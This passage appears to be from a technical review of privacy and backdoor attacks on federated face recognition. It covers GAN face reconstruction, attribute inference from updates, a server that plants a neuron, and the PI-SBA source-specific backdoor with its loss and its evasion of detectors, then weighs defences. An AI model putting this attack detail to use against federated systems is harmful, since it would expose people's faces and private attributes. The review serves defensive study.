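The face experiments used 400 small greyscale pictures of 40 people. In one test, 40 honest participants each held one person's pictures and the attacker had none, yet the generator produced a recognisable likeness of the targeted person. The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no measure of similarity. The participants also trained one after another, rather than having their updates averaged each round as in FedAvg.

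Differential privacy applied to individual pictures did not prevent the attack at loose settings. At a strict setting, both the generator and the face model failed. Hitaj and colleagues argue that secure aggregation would not help either, since the attacker needs only the shared model.

Melis, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, objected that the generator produces a typical member of a class, not a training picture. A model that can recognise the digit 9 must contain information about what a 9 looks like. They also knew of no real system in which one participant held all the data for a class. Both objections are much weaker in face recognition, because a typical picture of the class "Anna" is a likeness of Anna, and a phone may well hold all the training pictures of its owner.

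Federated face systems that keep class embeddings on the clients protect better against this attack. In FedFace, for example, the shared network has no output for Anna that a generator could target.

### Early results: attributes unrelated to the task

Melis and colleagues then showed that updates reveal more than the task requires. A client can subtract its own contribution from the change in the shared model to get the combined updates of the other clients. If there are only two clients, the result is the other client's exact update.

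The attacker has its own labelled pictures, for instance of faces with and without sunglasses. In each round it computes the updates that each kind of picture would produce, trains a classifier to tell them apart, and applies the classifier to the real updates. The attacker never changes the shared training and needs no pictures from the victim.

The tests on LFW measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a batch with the attribute than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The shared model learned tasks such as recognising gender or smiles, while the attacker looked for sunglasses, eyeglasses or race. The AUC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in all 16 combinations, and always 1.00 for sunglasses, although the attributes had almost no correlation with the task.

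These conditions favoured the attacker because there were only two participants, each update covered one batch, and in half of the victim's batches every picture had the attribute. With 12 participants, the AUC was about 0.8, and it fell further as more joined.

The researchers tested whether the attacker could detect a particular person's face among three or five participants under federated averaging, where an update covers a participant's whole dataset. That person appeared in 80% of one participant's pictures. The attack worked for two people and failed for two others. It could also detect the round in which a participant with pictures of a certain person joined, which would help identify that participant.

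The sceptical review *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) accepts that such inference can be more revealing in federated learning if a client's data concern only one or a few people. Learning that some customers in a company's archive wear glasses harms nobody in particular, but the same inference from a phone with only its owner's pictures reveals a fact about the owner.

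A server could, in principle, use this method as a defence. A dishonest client that trains on hundreds of portraits with added sunglasses probably leaves the same kind of trace as an honest client whose users wear them. The server could flag such clients for closer checks, but it would have to infer everyone's private attributes to find them. There seems to be no published test of this defence.

### A server that plants a neuron

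Melis and colleagues studied attackers who mostly observe. Gomes, Mendes and Vilela (2025), in *Active Attribute Inference Against Well-Generalized Models In Federated Learning*, studied a server that tampers with the model before sending it out, in order to infer one missing attribute of one target picture. The server needs to see only the sum of the updates, so secure aggregation does not stop the attack.

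The server modifies one neuron so that its input $z$ is positive for the target picture with the attribute, slightly negative for the target picture without it, and very negative for every other picture. The network uses an activation function whose slope is

$$\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } z>0,\\ a\,e^{z} & \text{if } z\le 0,\end{cases}$$

with a negative value of $a$. For $a=-1$, an input of 2 gives a slope of 1, an input of −0.1 gives −0.90, and an input of −10 gives almost exactly 0. The slope determines the sign of the neuron's gradient. After one round of training, the server can therefore tell from the change in this neuron whether the target picture was in the training data and, if so, which value the attribute had.

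The face experiment used CelebA, divided at random among ten clients. The shared model was an attribute classifier that predicted whether annotators had called a face attractive. Its input was 512 numbers computed from the picture, along with other labelled attributes. The attack targeted six attributes: lipstick, gender, heavy make-up, arched eyebrows, a big nose and youth.

In the practical evaluation, Gomes and colleagues measured the AUC only over the part of the ROC curve with at most 25% false positives. On this measure, the attack scored close to or above 80% for every attribute and above 90% for the best one, compared with 50% for guessing. An older approach, which checks once for each possible attribute value whether the picture was in the training data, did little better than guessing. The new attack was no better than guessing for pictures outside the training data.

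The attacker must already have the target picture's 512 numbers, the other attributes, the label for attractiveness and a dataset of similar faces. Anyone with those 512 numbers could probably predict gender or lipstick with an ordinary classifier trained on public faces. Gomes and colleagues answer that this would require a large labelled dataset, but CelebA is such a dataset, and they do not compare the two methods. The attacker's clearest gain may therefore be confirming that the person's picture was in the training data.

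The attack is also easy to notice because it reduces the model's performance to about the level of guessing in the round it happens, though the CelebA models recovered after a few more rounds. A client could also notice the negative $a$, which is an unusual setting.

Gomes and colleagues tested three defences that clients can run before local training.

- **Monitoring accuracy.** The client leaves the training if accuracy drops more than expected. On CelebA this missed up to about 13% of the attacks on average.
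- **Monitoring AUC.** This detected every attack on CelebA, but again the client has to leave.
- **Comparing neurons.** The client compares the weights of each neuron with those from the previous round and restores the old weights if they have changed too much. This detected almost every attack and reduced the attacker to guessing, and the client could keep training.

The researchers chose the thresholds for the AUC and neuron checks that gave the best results, but a client could not know these thresholds beforehand. Early in training, the neurons change a lot even without an attack, which can cause false alarms. A phone that takes part only once has no earlier model for comparison. The researchers argue that clipping and added noise would fail, but they base this mainly on earlier work on a related attack and did not test these defences against their own.

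### PI-SBA: generating the missing faces

Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios*, combined privacy inference with a backdoor in an attack called PI-SBA. The attacker is a client that has pictures of only some of the people on a fixed list. If it adds a trigger to those pictures alone, the backdoor may not work on anyone else. PI-SBA therefore generates pictures of the other people on the list, then trains the backdoor on them.

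As in the attack by Hitaj and colleagues, the shared model guides a generator. The generator's loss rewards four things:

- the model assigns each generated picture to one person with high confidence;
- the picture produces strong responses inside the network, as real training pictures tend to;
- the pictures are spread evenly over everyone on the list;
- pictures assigned to the same person differ from one another.

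The last two are meant to avoid a weakness of the 2017 attack, which produced nearly identical pictures of a single class.

A classifier can assign high confidence to pictures that look nothing like a face, because its training never required it to reject them. The dishonest client therefore adds some generated pictures to its own training data under the target's name. This trains the shared model to separate them from real pictures of the missing people, so the generator has to produce more realistic pictures. Pictures that score well enough go into a supplementary dataset.

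The only evidence that the generated faces resemble real people is a set of examples, with no measurement of how closely each face matches the person's identity. A model that chooses from a fixed list of people may label a picture "Anna" even if it is still too far from her reference to help an attack on verification.

### Confining the trigger to chosen people

In the second stage, PI-SBA trains a source-specific backdoor. Mei and colleagues imagine a company that wants the shared model to fail for a competitor's customers but not for its own. If Ben is a chosen person and Anna is the target, the trigger should make the model label Ben "Anna" but should not affect Carl. The loss is

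$$L_{\text{cs}}=L\big(f(x_s^*),y_t\big)+0.1\,L\big(f(x_{ns}^*),y_{ns}\big)+0.1\,L\big(f(x),y\big).$$

The asterisk marks a picture with the trigger. The first term is small when the model $f$ labels triggered pictures of the chosen people, $x_s^*$, with the target's name, $y_t$. The second is small when $f$ still recognises everyone else in pictures with the trigger, and the third is small when $f$ recognises people in pictures without it. If the client has no real pictures of Ben or Carl, it can use the generated ones.

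The factors of 0.1 give a mistake on Carl a tenth of the weight of a failure on Ben, so the loss prioritises success over confinement. The client multiplies its update by three before sending it.

### The experiment on YouTube Faces

The face model was AlexNet, an older network design, trained for closed-set identification on aligned faces from YouTube Faces. Each of the 100 clients had at least 1,000 pictures, counting rotated, cropped and flipped copies. Ten clients took part in each of 500 rounds. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and at least one of the attacker's clients took part in every round. The trigger was an 8-by-8 block of random pixels added digitally to the picture.

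Mei and colleagues set the unevenness of the data with the index

$$HI=1-\frac{n_c-1}{N-1},$$

where $N$ is the number of people on the list and $n_c$ is the number whose pictures each client holds. Their description of the set-up does not give $N$ for the face model. At the index of 0.6 that they used, each client has pictures of about 40% of the people. With 11 people, for example, it would have five.

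The table gives the results on faces. All figures are percentages except the loss of clean accuracy, which is in percentage points. Detection rates are averages over ten experiments.

| | One person chosen | Three chosen | Five chosen | Ordinary backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 71 | 68 | 59 | – |
| Clean accuracy lost | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Backdoor score | 81 | 78 | 74 | – |
| Detected by Neural Cleanse | 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
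| Detected by Activation Clustering | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

Attack success was lower on faces than on handwritten digits (81%, 76% and 74%) or CIFAR-10 (78%, 75% and 65%). It fell as the attacker chose more people, perhaps because the model then had to learn a more complicated boundary between the people for whom the trigger should work and everyone else. Clean accuracy also fell most on faces, though the study does not report the accuracy itself.

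Mei and colleagues measured the generator's benefit on digits and CIFAR-10, where it raised the success of ordinary backdoor attacks by 20% to 60% when the data were extremely uneven. They did not repeat this comparison on faces, so it is unclear whether the generated faces were needed.

The attackers may also have had enough real pictures between them to share those instead of using the generator. If each of the ten dishonest clients has pictures of a random 40% of the people, the chance that at least one has pictures of Ben is $1-0.6^{10}$, or 99.4%. Sharing would help much less if the clients were phones that each held one person's face, but public photographs of Ben might serve the same purpose.

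### The backdoor score

Attack success does not show whether the trigger spares other people, so Mei and colleagues also report a backdoor score:

$$BS=\frac{2S_1S_2}{S_1+S_2}.$$

$S_1$ is the share of triggered pictures of chosen people that the model labels with any wrong name. $S_2$ is the share of triggered pictures of everyone else that it still labels correctly. Because $S_1$ counts every error, a trigger that made the model label Ben as "Carl" every time would get a perfect score if the model still labelled everyone else correctly, even though it never produced the target label "Anna".

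It is also unclear from the score how far the backdoor was confined to the chosen people. With one chosen person, $S_1$ must be at least 71%, because the model gave the target's name to 71% of the triggered pictures. If $S_1$ is exactly 71%, a score of 81% implies that $S_2$ is about 94%. If the model misidentified every triggered picture of the chosen person, $S_1$ is 100% and $S_2$ is only 68%. The model may therefore have given a wrong name to between 6% and 32% of other people's triggered pictures. With five chosen people, the range is about 1% to 41%.

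Some of those errors would occur without a backdoor, because the model also misidentifies clean pictures. Reporting $S_1$, $S_2$ and the error rates on the same pictures without the trigger would show how well the confinement works.

### Why the detectors missed it

Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that works on everyone, so it misses a trigger that works only on Ben. A trigger that works on five chosen people instead of one affects more of the defender's pictures, which may explain the higher detection rate.

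Ten experiments give only a rough estimate of each detection rate. The 95% confidence interval extends to 31% for zero detections out of ten, and runs from 12% to 74% for four out of ten. The results support a large difference between source-specific and ordinary backdoors, but do not establish a trend as the number of chosen people rises from one to five. The study also reports no false alarm rate for models without a backdoor, so the 100% detection of ordinary backdoors may overstate how useful the two methods are.

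Searching every pair of source and target separately might find the trigger, but it would take much more computation. Activation Clustering did somewhat better, perhaps because pictures of strangers labelled "Anna" can stand out from her real pictures no matter how many people the attacker chose. In a federation, though, only the dishonest clients would have the poisoned pictures that Activation Clustering needs.

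### No test at the server

Mei and colleagues state that PI-SBA evades state-of-the-art defences, but they tested it against only these two detectors. They ran no defence at the server because, they argue, honest updates already differ greatly when clients hold images of different people, and secure aggregation hides individual updates.

Both problems are real, but they do not justify leaving out every such defence. Norm clipping can run on the clients and does not depend on honest updates being similar. It would also counter the scaling that PI-SBA relies on. On handwritten digits, multiplying the malicious update by three raised attack success by as much as 50%. Without scaling, PI-SBA might still succeed, but more slowly, as repeated unscaled attacks did against clipping in the BackFed benchmark.

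FoolsGold would also be worth testing, because ten dishonest clients with the same goal may send similar updates. However, if each client trained on different generated faces, the updates could be too dissimilar for FoolsGold to detect.

Mei and colleagues did not measure how long the backdoor lasts after the attackers leave. They did not design PI-SBA to persist, so they expect that backdoor removal methods could work, though such methods may also lower clean accuracy.

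### Protections against the leakage

No single protection covers all these attacks, because they use different information.

| Protection | What it would make harder | Cost or gap |
|---|---|---|
| Class embeddings stay on the clients | generating faces for named people | training needs another way to keep people apart, and the shared network can still leak attributes |
| Secure aggregation | recovering pictures from one client's update, and linking an attribute to a client | the server cannot filter individual updates, and attacks through the shared model still work |
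| User-level differential privacy | inferring anything specific to one client | a large loss of accuracy unless very many clients take part |
| Comparing neurons between rounds | attribute inference by a server that alters the model | storage, false alarms, and no use to a client that joins once |
| Training on disguised pictures (Anti-GAN) | generating realistic faces | lower accuracy, and no test on faces |
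| Withholding the shared model from clients | generating faces on a client | clients can no longer train locally |

Keeping class embeddings on the clients is probably the most direct obstacle to PI-SBA, because the generator needs an output for each person. This defence would not stop a client that has a photograph of Ben. A server could also still infer that Ben's phone holds pictures of someone in sunglasses.

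Melis and colleagues' attack becomes less successful as groups grow, which suggests that secure aggregation works better in large groups. Secure aggregation has no effect on a generator that uses only the shared model. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) also lists an attack that infers participants' private properties from the global model despite secure aggregation.

Differential privacy has to protect a user's whole dataset, because protecting each picture separately leaves a user exposed if their phone contributes a hundred pictures of the same face. Melis and colleagues tried user-level protection while training a gender classifier on LFW, but the model did not converge with 30 or fewer participants. They expect reasonable accuracy only with thousands of participants. If the server is the suspected attacker, the noise must also be added to the update before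 the server receives it.

Simpler defences did not prevent this inference in tests on written reviews. When participants shared only 10% of their parameter changes, the AUC for inferring a reviewer's region fell from 0.93 to 0.84. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the AUC to as much as 0.99.

*Exploiting Defenses against GAN-Based Feature Inference Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhang and Luo, 2020) describes Anti-GAN, which changes the pictures that clients train on. Each client trains a generator to produce pictures that keep the features useful for classification but look distorted to people. The client then blends each real picture with a generated one and trains the shared model on the result. On handwritten digits, an equal blend reduced accuracy by 5% of its original value, while training on generated pictures alone reduced it by 22.4%.

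An attacker could still recover some recognisable digits, especially when the blend contained more of the real picture. On CIFAR-10, the recovered images showed little that a person could identify. Faces may be harder to protect without losing more accuracy, because a blurred portrait can still be recognisable and the distortion removes fine details that often distinguish one person from another.

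Mei and colleagues suggest restricting clients' access to the shared model during training, so that they can only upload data. The generator would then have no discriminator. But a client needs the model's parameters to compute an update, and if it uploads pictures instead, the server holds the faces that federated learning was supposed to keep on the clients.
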